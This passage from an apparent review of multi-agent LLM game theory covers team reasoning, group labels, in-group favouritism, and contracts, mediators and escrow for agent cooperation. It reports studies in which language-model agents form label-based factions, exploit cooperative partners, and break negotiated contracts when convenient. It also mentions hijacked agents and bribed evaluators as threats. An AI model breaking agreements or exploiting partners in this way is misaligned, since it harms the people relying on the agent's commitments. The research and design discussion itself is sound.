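As in the smaller game with two 10s and a 9, a team reasoner has reason to choose the 9 because it is unique. Aiming for a 10 now averages only 3⅓, so the 9 is better for the pair unless both like risk enough to prefer the gamble.

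The main rival account is *cognitive hierarchy theory*, in which players reason individually but to different depths. The shallowest players choose at random. Players at the next level assume that everyone else chooses at random, so a 10 has an expected payoff of 10 × ¼ = 2.5 and the 9 has one of 9 × ¼ = 2.25. These players choose a 10, and so do players who expect to meet them.

| Explanation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Game with three 10s and a 9 |
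|---|---|---|
| **Team reasoning** | Cooperate | The 9 |
| **Altruism (λ above 1)** | Cooperate | Depends on what the player expects |
| **Similarity (b above ½)** | Cooperate | The 9 |
| **Following the hint in "team"** | Cooperate | The hint doesn't single out an option |
| **Cognitive hierarchy** | Defect | A 10 |

The first four explanations can't be told apart in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but some of them can in the coordination game. Altruism makes no difference in that game, just as in Hi-Lo. Similarity is still hard to separate out, because a player who expects the other to choose the same kind of option also compares 3⅓ with 9.

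Karpus and Gold point out that any test of team reasoning also assumes that people would reason as a team in the situation being tested, and that the experimenter knows what the team wants. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

### Tests on people

In experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, choices in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, while those in Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The difference may come from another set of tasks in the same sessions, which used words instead of numbers. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to pick a favourite. Bardsley and colleagues suggest that people carried these habits over to the number games, where the 9 is the odd one out and a 10 is the natural favourite.

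This would fit Bacharach's view that players do not control how they frame a game. But it weakens the Amsterdam result, because someone who has just practised spotting the odd one out could choose the 9 without thinking about the group.

Faillo and colleagues (2013) showed players three options as slices of a pie. In one game, matching on the first slice pays 9 and 10, on the second 10 and 9, and on the third 9 each. The first two are mirror images, so team reasoning again favours the unique option, the third slice.

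Karpus and Gold report that the most common choice agreed with team reasoning in 7 of the 11 games. This count doesn't favour team reasoning over cognitive hierarchy theory, which can also explain 7. Both theories fit three of the games, only team reasoning fits another four, and only cognitive hierarchy theory fits the remaining four.

In three of the four games where team reasoning failed, the outcome it recommended was no more equal than the other two outcomes in which the players matched, and its payoffs were worse. In the fourth, the recommended outcome was less equal and no better. Aligned interests did not guarantee success either. In two of the games, the players always received the same payoff as each other, but team reasoning was common in one and relatively rare in the other.

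Faillo and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the theory. People may identify with a group only when the outcome it would aim for looks good and fair, or they may want what is best for the group but not notice that a unique option is easier to match on. Both are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame a wrong prediction on players who did not identify with the group or did not see what was best for it.

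Players in these games have no reason to double-cross each other, but players in a social dilemma do. The simplest way to test framing in a social dilemma is to rename the game. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment that did this with 100 people. They played a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much money to put into a pool that grows and is then split equally. People told it was the "Teamwork Game" contributed 60% of their money on average, and those told it was the "Taxation Game" contributed 40%.

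The name doesn't change the payoffs, so it should not affect a selfish person who understands the rules. But it could make other people feel like a group, lead them to expect more from one another, or suggest what a decent person would do. The experiment shows that "we"-framing can increase cooperation in a dilemma, but not that it does so through team reasoning.

### Words of unity

Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the naming experiment with agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four agents each started with $20, and the experimenters multiplied their pooled contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally. Each dollar an agent contributed returned 40 cents to that agent and $1.60 to the group as a whole. In each of ten games, two agents had the name "Teamwork Game" in their private notes and the other two had "Taxation Game". The difference in contributions between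 the two pairs was in the same direction as in people, but larger.

In another version, two agents had read the sentences "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other". The other two had read sentences about usefulness, profit and making a deal. The "family" agents contributed about 65% of their money, and the "profit" agents about 30%. In related games without such sentences, agents with the same $20 contributed between 35% and 39%. If the games are comparable, most of the gap came from the "family" sentences raising contributions, and the "profit" sentences lowered them only slightly.

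The framing cost the agents that received it money. At those rates, each "family" agent puts in $13 and each "profit" agent $6. The pool grows to $60.80, and each agent gets $15.20 back. A "family" agent ends up with $22.20 and a "profit" agent with $29.20. If only one firm's agent has a cooperative prompt, that firm has the same problem as a team reasoner among individual reasoners.

The effect also faded over five rounds. Contributions in the "Teamwork" condition fell from 75% to 55%, and those in the "Taxation" condition rose from 30% to 45%, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 10. The agents received the results after each round and may have been adjusting to one another.

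These results are weak evidence about group reasoning, because an agent that has just read "mine is also yours" hardly needs to work out what would be best for the group before it contributes. GPT-4o mini also seems to overreact to social cues in general. When Sreedhar and colleagues made contributions public, the average contribution rose from about 35% to 60%, while the effect in people is only 6%.

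### Teams with a score to win

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) gave agents a group goal as well as a group label. Six agents running on the same model played a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b", so the wording did not favour cooperation.

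In one condition there were no teams, and each agent tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three played only against each other, and each agent tried to get the highest team score. In the last, agents played both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals. The table gives each condition's average cooperation rate over five tournaments.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
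|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

A team goal did not make agents more cooperative in general. Phi-4 cooperated less when it faced only rivals. The gains for Qwen3 and Phi-4 in the last condition came mainly from games between teammates, where cooperation raises the team's score whatever the other agent does, so these agents may just have been following their instructions. Cogito cooperated most when all its opponents were rivals, but it did worst on questions about the game, so its higher rates probably don't reflect a better grasp of team play.

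Tonini and Galke found more cooperation even in the opening round of a match, when an agent did not know whom it was facing. Qwen3's rate rose from 27% without teams to 39% in the last condition, and Phi-4's rose from 29% to 43%. This might look like a general spirit of cooperation, but an individual calculation could produce it too. An unknown opponent is a teammate with probability 2/5. If it cooperates with probability q, then cooperating instead of defecting changes the expected score of the agent's team by

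0.4 × (3 − 2q) − 0.6 × (1 + q) = 0.6 − 1.4q.

This is positive when q is below 3/7, or about 43%. Agents that cared only about their team's total for that round could therefore settle at that cooperation rate, which is close to the rates for Qwen3 and Phi-4. The match may be a coincidence, since the agents also had personal goals and later rounds to consider. But such rates do not require team reasoning, because Bacharach's benefactors, who adopt the team's goal but still choose individually, could produce them.

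### Playing against oneself

A model's own name might work as a group label, or as evidence that the other player will make the same choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested the name's effect in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or as the model itself. It also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

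Under similarity-based reasoning, a model that believes it is playing itself should contribute more, especially if it is maximizing only its own payoff. A player who contributes a point gets 0.8 back, a net loss of 0.2. If the other player matches the contribution with probability b, the first player gets another 0.8b on average, so contributing raises its expected payoff when b is above ¼.

The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent. Each figure comes from 100 games per condition.

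| Model | Both told to be collective | Neither | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The selfish models behaved as similarity-based reasoning predicts. The collective models contributed less, which neither similarity nor group feeling would explain. Long and Teplica suggest that they may have become wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The prompts also named the wrong opponent, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama was playing Qwen. The prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4's output in one game included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder".

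When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, none of the average differences exceeded 1.3 points. When both players had selfish prompts, Llama and Qwen now contributed less on average if told they were playing against themselves. In a third version, each model actually played three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt then contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, the opposite of its earlier response, and GPT-4o showed no significant effect. A developer can expect a model's own name to change its behaviour, but cannot predict the direction without testing the exact prompt.

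### Matching without communication

Coordination games avoid some of these problems because the players have no reason to distrust each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. The prompt asked a model to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or coordinate with a partner. Aharon and colleagues then calculated how often two randomly chosen players would give the same answer.

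When the instruction was only to pick an option, models matched one another more often than people did. When it was to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Shared habits, such as a tendency to pick options in the middle, can evidently produce matches without any attempt to coordinate. Models from the same family matched especially often because their answers varied less. A high matching rate is therefore not a sign of reasoning about what "we" should choose.

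If the models were working from that question, more reasoning should probably help. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open models from OpenAI and found no improvement. The larger one, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so this rule fails whenever the partner sees a different order. Asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised the scores to human level or above, but asking for the answer that would stand out most to humans had little effect.

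None of the four experiments on models isolated group reasoning.

| Experiment | What changed | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sreedhar and colleagues** | A group label or words of unity | Following a hint |
| **Tonini and Galke** | A group label and a group goal together | Pursuing the stated goal individually |
| **Long and Teplica** | The opponent's identity | Similarity, or suspicion of the prompt |
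| **Aharon and colleagues** | The instruction to pick, guess or coordinate | Shared habits and cultural knowledge |

A better test could use the game with three 10s and a 9. The experimenter would shuffle the options, pair models from different developers so that the two are less likely to be similar, and give every model the same goal of earning points. Half the prompts would include the question "what should you choose?" and half "what should the two of you choose?" If more models chose the 9 when given the second question, neither altruism nor the goal could explain the difference, and the wording would not have revealed the answer. The models' written reasoning could then show whether they had compared plans for the pair or just picked the odd one out.

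### What happens when models reason more

Long and Teplica cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), in which seven models played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Models without a reasoning stage mostly cooperated, while models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often defected. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also reports lower contributions from reasoning models.

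One possible reason is that the argument for defection is short and needs no assumptions about the other players, so a model that thinks for longer is likely to find it. The argument for team reasoning requires common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group, and few prompts give a model grounds to believe that.

But more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. When Gemini was given a similarity score, extra reasoning brought the point at which it switched to cooperation closer to the theoretical threshold. Reasoning may therefore make a model follow whichever argument its prompt best supports. In a one-shot dilemma where each agent is told to maximise its own points, the best-supported argument is for defection, and recent models almost always defect.

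Results from GPT-4o mini may therefore be a poor guide to current models. Long and Teplica also cite a 2025 experiment by Backmann and colleagues that gave models dilemmas with a moral side, such as whether to help fund protections for users. GPT-4o mini, which responded so strongly to "we are family," was unusually cooperative to begin with. It made the moral choice most often in the experiment, though no model did so consistently when that choice conflicted with payoff.

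### When labels divide a group

A group label that covers only some of the agents can cause trouble even when they all share one goal. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and nobody gains by it.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do the same when they can see which model family each one belongs to. Groups had 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight families, such as Gemma, Qwen and GLM. In the game Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader every round and sends a message to two others. The group succeeds if at least three quarters of the agents vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. It doesn't matter which leader they choose, and no agent gains from having a leader from its own family.

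In a second game, Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another until only a few remain. Again the whole group succeeds or fails together.

Del Giudice and colleagues recorded which agents tended to adopt one another's votes and scored how closely the resulting clusters matched model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores were 0.02 to 0.08 when the agents could not see any labels, and rose to 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion when they could see the true families.

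The models were responding to the labels rather than to similarities in how they wrote. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might appear as Gemma, the clusters mostly followed the false labels. Clusters also formed around meaningless colour names such as teal and coral. In one version of Exclusion, they matched the colours almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95.

These factions made the groups less effective. With visible labels, groups took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The harm tended to grow with group size. In Exclusion, labels cut the success rate by 11% with 9 agents and by 39% with 12. Labelled groups were also about 10% less likely to answer a difficult science question correctly when they had to elect a leader whose answer would count as their own.

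In Leader Election, agents were drawn towards their own labels, and the factions were just as strong when one family was larger as when all were the same size. Labels could in principle have helped, because the task is a coordination problem with many equally good solutions, and a group with one large family could have treated that family's candidate as the obvious choice. In the terms of the team-reasoning argument, every agent had the right goal U for the whole group, but the labels suggested a smaller group S.

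Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while letting the system that coordinates them keep a record. This seems sensible when agents already share a goal. If their goals differ, hiding the names has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't know it is facing a copy of itself cannot use that fact as a reason to cooperate.

### Labels, stakes and what agents see others do

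The agents in Leader Election had nothing of their own to lose. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that this matters a great deal. Chen divided agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, usually eight agents in two groups, and tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. An agent had 10 points to divide between a member of its own group and an outsider. Chen measured favouritism as the points it gave the member minus the points it gave the outsider.

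When the agent could not keep any points, the group name alone had a large effect, typically about 6 points on the twelve OpenAI models that clearly responded to it. When the agent could keep points for itself, the effect fell to about 2 points and was small under every wording. The wording mattered much more when the agent could not keep points. In that case, replacing "group" with "team" pushed two of the models to the maximum of 10. A prompt that makes an agent sound like a loyal team member may therefore have much less influence when loyalty requires the agent to give something up.

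Experience had a stronger effect. Having seen ten rounds in which the agents shared out points added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, even when agents could keep points for themselves. The agents also favoured strangers with the same group name.

Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows the average favouritism of four models after they saw a history in which each group favoured itself, everyone shared equally, or the agent's own group favoured the other group.

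| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that these agents conform to what they have seen and have no fixed loyalty to their group. A further test supports this. When a member of the agent's group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member.

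Favouritism of this kind is not team reasoning either. The total is always 10 points, so a team of all the agents does equally well however the points are divided. An agent that wanted only the highest total for its own group would do equally well by keeping the points or giving them to another member. Neither aim explains why an agent would copy a group that gives its points to outsiders.

Conformity may also help explain the factions in Leader Election. When agents have no personal stake, even a bare label influences them strongly. Once agents with the same label have voted together for a round or two, the others have a pattern to copy. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test closed models, and some of the newest ones might not start such a pattern. In Chen's live games, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points equally between the groups almost every time.

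For Astra and Sonnet, that fairness depended on how the games began. They opened with equal splits, received equal splits in return, and kept splitting equally. When Chen gave them an invented history of favouritism, they copied it. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own. If two firms send agents like Astra or Sonnet to work together, the first few exchanges may therefore influence the agents' later conduct more than being told they are a team.

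## Contracts among AI agents: what experiments found

Some experiments let AI agents agree on transfers before they play. Unlike telling agents that they are a team, this changes their payoffs. The method comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward.

### Agents that learn to contract

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds contracts to a *Markov game*, a game in steps where the agents' combined actions determine each agent's reward and the situation they face next. Before play, one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions. If the others accept, the transfers are binding.

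Their main theorem is that if the agents can observe the full state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* achieves the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game onward, so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

In the two firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, if only the row firm can propose terms, the column firm will accept any contract that leaves it slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The row firm therefore has no reason to let the deal fail or to offer much more, and it keeps almost the whole gain from cooperation. The theorem guarantees a high total payoff, but not that the firms will share it fairly.

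A contract can deter an action only if the action can be detected and the penalty can be made large enough. Haupt and colleagues also prove that a wider range of contracts raises welfare even when agents observe only part of the state.

An earlier version of this work, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), found that standard learning algorithms could reach socially optimal behaviour with contracts. The tests included simple one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution control and shared resources. Agents may try a good contract before they have learned to play well under it, do badly and learn to refuse it. Haupt and colleagues reduce this problem with a training method adapted from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to pursue many different goals.

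Such agents need training for each game, whereas a language model can read a new contract and respond at once. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 agents contracts of the same kind. The experimenters fixed the form of each contract, and a randomly chosen agent decided the size of the transfer. In a Prisoner's Dilemma about prices, one agent worked out that a $15 penalty would reduce the profit for breaking the agreement from $30 to $15, which is less than the $20 it would earn by keeping it.

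Contracts tripled the total payoff in that game, and raised it by 40% in a public goods game and by 33% in Harvest, where agents gather apples that regrow faster when more apples are nearby. In one run of the public goods game, an agent refused every contract and contributed nothing, and the others began to copy it. The Harvest agents did worse when Yan and colleagues let them also choose whom to contract with and for how long. Each condition had only five or ten runs, so this early demonstration gives only rough estimates of the effects.

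### How CoopEval works

Yan and colleagues mainly compared agents with and without contracts. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts, repetition, reputation and mediators, using the same models and games for all four. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

The four dilemmas have different incentives. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 unit or put it in a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share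 the returns. The investor wants to invest if the other player will share, but the other player always does better by keeping everything.

| Game | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Public goods** | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Trust Game** | 10 | 4 | 10 |

A CoopEval contract assigns each action a whole number, the amount that a player who takes it receives from the other players or pays to them. The last column gives the smallest whole-number bonus for cooperating, relative to every other action, that makes cooperation at least as good as the alternatives whatever the others do, and sometimes better.

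The agents go through four stages:

1. Each agent proposes a contract.
2. Each agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The one with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winner, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
4. They play the game, with the contract's payments added if it is in force.

The prompts label the actions A0, A1 and so on, so a model can't choose to cooperate just because an action's name sounds good. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

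The models proposed the best contracts in games where a small payment was enough. In the public goods game, where any positive whole number works, 94% of contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did the same for cooperating. Qwen's Prisoner's Dilemma contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant, which happens only if the bonus is exactly 1 and agents don't care which action they take. The Trust Game needs a bonus of 10, and most models' contracts succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time, though Claude's reached 83%.

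The Trust Game is also the only one of the four in which the players have different roles. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) similarly found that agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings when they negotiated their own contracts, which ranged from formal to natural language.

### What the theorem leaves open

CoopEval's theorem covers any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. Contracts let the players reach the preferred payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mediators do too. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation also do if the game is likely enough to continue.

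For contracts, the proof has everyone who does their part collect an amount M from each of the others, where M is more than anyone could gain by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, M could be 2, and the payments cancel out if both players cooperate. Each player proposes this contract, approves no other, signs it and cooperates. If a different contract wins, each player refuses it and defects. No player can gain by being the only one to depart from this plan.

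But it is also an equilibrium for every agent to refuse every contract and defect. Haupt and colleagues' theorem rules out such failures, at least in the two-firm example, because the column firm alone decides whether the row firm's offer takes effect. CoopEval's agents decide simultaneously at each stage, so they need some assurance about what the others will do. However, no single agent can dictate the terms, and an equal split is easier to reach.

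### Mediators and other alternatives

In CoopEval, a *mediator* is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. The agents know its rule in advance. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does.

Delegating is never worse than defecting independently. If the other agent delegates, delegating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, because the mediator then defects on the other agent's behalf. If the other agent acts independently, the mediator defects for the agent that delegates, so delegating brings the same payoff as defecting. The mediator works much like Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with copies of itself, but the agents don't have to reveal their own code. No money changes hands, so a mediator can't compensate an agent as a contract can. Agents propose and vote on mediators as they do on contracts.

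With repetition, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma immediately raises an agent's payoff by 1, but if its partner then stops cooperating, the agent loses 1 in every later round, and it can expect four of those on average. With reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent play. A fuller version of the record also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

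### How much the models cooperated

The table scales each game's payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
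| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Mediators** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the best average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediators 0.77. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, and with more players it is more likely that at least one will fail to do so. Agents signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to a mediator, and once they had signed, the best action was easy to see.

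The reputation results are surprisingly poor, given the theorem that the fuller record can support full cooperation. In 58% of the decisions, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde suggests that a contract states explicitly how incentives change, whereas agents have to interpret a history. The agents also had no shared rule for deciding which past defections were justified, so a different reputation system might do better.

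Contracts seem to have worked by changing incentives rather than by making the agents feel like a group. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, the most common themes were individual payoff and equilibrium play. Conformity to social norms and concern about inequality almost never appeared.

### When successful models spread

Users may switch to the agents that earn them the most, and without a contract those are usually the defectors. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary game theory. All the models started with equal shares of a population, and at each of 1,000 steps, those with higher payoffs gained share at the expense of the others. A model that earned 1 point more than another increased its share relative to the other's by about 10% per step.

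| Device | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediators** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device to support cooperation, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured cooperative play. Models that profit from others' mistakes can do well at first, but their advantage shrinks as the models they exploit disappear. In one set of public goods games with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest to second-lowest.

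This is good evidence that cooperation under contracts doesn't depend on unusually generous agents. But only the mix of the six models could change. The models didn't learn new strategies, and nobody trained one to look for loopholes in contracts, which a firm with money at stake might do.

### Where contracts did badly

Payoffs were sometimes very unequal even when the total was high. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone defects. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Gemini without reasoning 1.64, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. In theory, an agent can protect itself by refusing a bad contract, but it has to recognise the contract as bad and predict correctly how the others will play. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's average varied greatly between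 runs, so a few large payments probably account for much of the loss.

Contracts also did poorly in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as an additional check. Each of two hunters chooses between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Neither wants to abandon a partner who is hunting the stag, so the problem is assuring each hunter that the other will hunt it too. Hi-Lo poses the same problem, but in the stag hunt the worse choice, the hare, is also the safer one.

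The best outcome gives a score of 5. The models averaged 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two kinds of reputation. Reputation, which had done worst in the dilemmas, did best here. Contracts were the only device that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, and Qwen scored about the same with contracts as without any device.

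An agent in a stag hunt already has reason to cooperate with a cooperative partner, so a record of the partner's past cooperation may be enough. A contract adds three decisions before the hunt, and a weak model can make a mistake in any of them. Two firms whose agents only need to agree on a data format might therefore do better with a shared record of each agent's past choices than with a system of penalties.

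The procedure for choosing a contract also matters. Usually at least one proposal won every agent's approval, so one capable model could often supply a contract for the whole group. If the agents had received all the proposals and had to choose one without voting, they would have faced a serious coordination problem. Tewolde cautions that the scores apply to particular versions of each device, and that other versions could rank differently.

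### Enforcement outside the laboratory

In CoopEval, the program that enforced contracts observed every action perfectly, transferred points at no cost and never let a player withdraw. Real-world enforcement is more expensive and less reliable. Contracts raised the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.10 to 1.84, so they would have been worth using in that game only if enforcement cost each player less than about 0.75 points.

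In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and broke them when it was convenient. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or giving the agents a reason to preserve a longer relationship, made violations less common but often reduced payoffs substantially. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives.

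Several such institutions exist or are under development for agents that buy and sell services. The simplest is a payment authorisation, which shows that an owner has allowed an agent to spend money, but not that the seller delivered anything. In *RAILS*, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) distinguish payment and authorisation from *clearing*, the decision about whether an agent met its obligation and who should be paid. They work for a company that proposes its own clearing system, but the distinction is sound.

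*Escrow* adds security by holding the money until the work is finished. It can run on a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single party controls. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this on the Ethereum blockchain. A client deposits the fee, a provider submits the work, and a named evaluator approves or rejects it. Only the evaluator can mark a submitted job as completed. CryptoSlate reports that the client gets the money back if the job expires, so a provider could finish the work and still go unpaid if the evaluator doesn't respond.

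The program can check that the money is there, that the deadline has passed and that the right evaluator gave the verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. Suppose a job pays 2 and careful work costs the provider 1 more than careless work. Suppose also that the evaluator rejects 80% of careless work and, by mistake, 10% of careful work. A careful provider then expects to earn 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and a careless one 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so careful work is more profitable.

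If the provider could bribe the evaluator to approve careless work, it would receive the full 2, so it would gain from any bribe below 1.2. To prevent this, the evaluator must stand to lose at least that much or have some other reason to be honest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists bribery among the main threats to this kind of escrow. One party might also secretly control both the provider and the evaluator, or fill the pool of evaluators with false identities.

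ERC-8183 also holds only the client's money. That works for a purchase, but in the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma either side can defect, so both would have to deposit money. They could do this by setting up two jobs, with each firm as the client in one and the provider in the other.

Other designs try to replace the evaluator's judgement with technical evidence. *TessPay* (2026) proposes holding the payment while the agent produces cryptographic evidence that it carried out the task. The evidence might show that a website sent certain data, or that a particular program ran inside a protected part of a processor. This can reveal that an agent never did the work, but not that it did the work badly.

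*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and blocks forbidden actions before they happen. The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action showing that the action complies with the contract. A checker called the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is valid, and otherwise returns the reason for the refusal. A contract for travel bookings, for instance, could rule out any hotel that the client hasn't approved. When the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal, the program releases the money. If the deadline comes first, the client gets a refund. Even a hijacked agent can't break the clauses, provided that all its actions pass through the Airlock. But the clauses have to be precise enough for a proof, which excludes requirements such as "write code that is easy to maintain".

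| Device | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment authorisation** | The owner permitted the payment | The seller did the work |
| **Escrow with an evaluator** | The deposit, the deadline and who gave the verdict | The verdict is right |
| **Escrow with evidence of execution** | A program ran or a website sent certain data | The result is good |
| **Proof-checked actions** | Each action and the final goal satisfy the formal clauses | Anything the clauses leave out |

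For the two firms, these devices could enforce a clause that requires each agent to deliver, by Friday, code that passes an agreed set of tests. An agent could still comply while doing careless work that the tests don't catch.

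## Contracts and group-minded agents tested together

Suppose a contract makes both firms' agents deliver but cannot depend on how carefully they work. When both deliver, each firm gets 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent then decides how hard to work. High effort costs the agent's own firm 2 but improves the shared program, which brings each firm 1.5.

| | High effort | Low effort |
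|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Low effort** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent that works hard leaves its own firm 0.5 worse off and the other firm 1.5 better off. Low effort is therefore the dominant strategy, and each firm gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both agents worked hard. The contract has solved one Prisoner's Dilemma but leaves another, over effort. A larger payment for delivery doesn't help, because an agent collects it at either level of effort.

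High effort also raises the total by 1. An agent that puts weight λ on total welfare therefore works hard if λ is above 0.5. Huang and colleagues base their case for prosocial agents on situations like this. They support it with a theorem and with experiments that pair different kinds of agent with different kinds of contract.

### The cooperation-gap theorem

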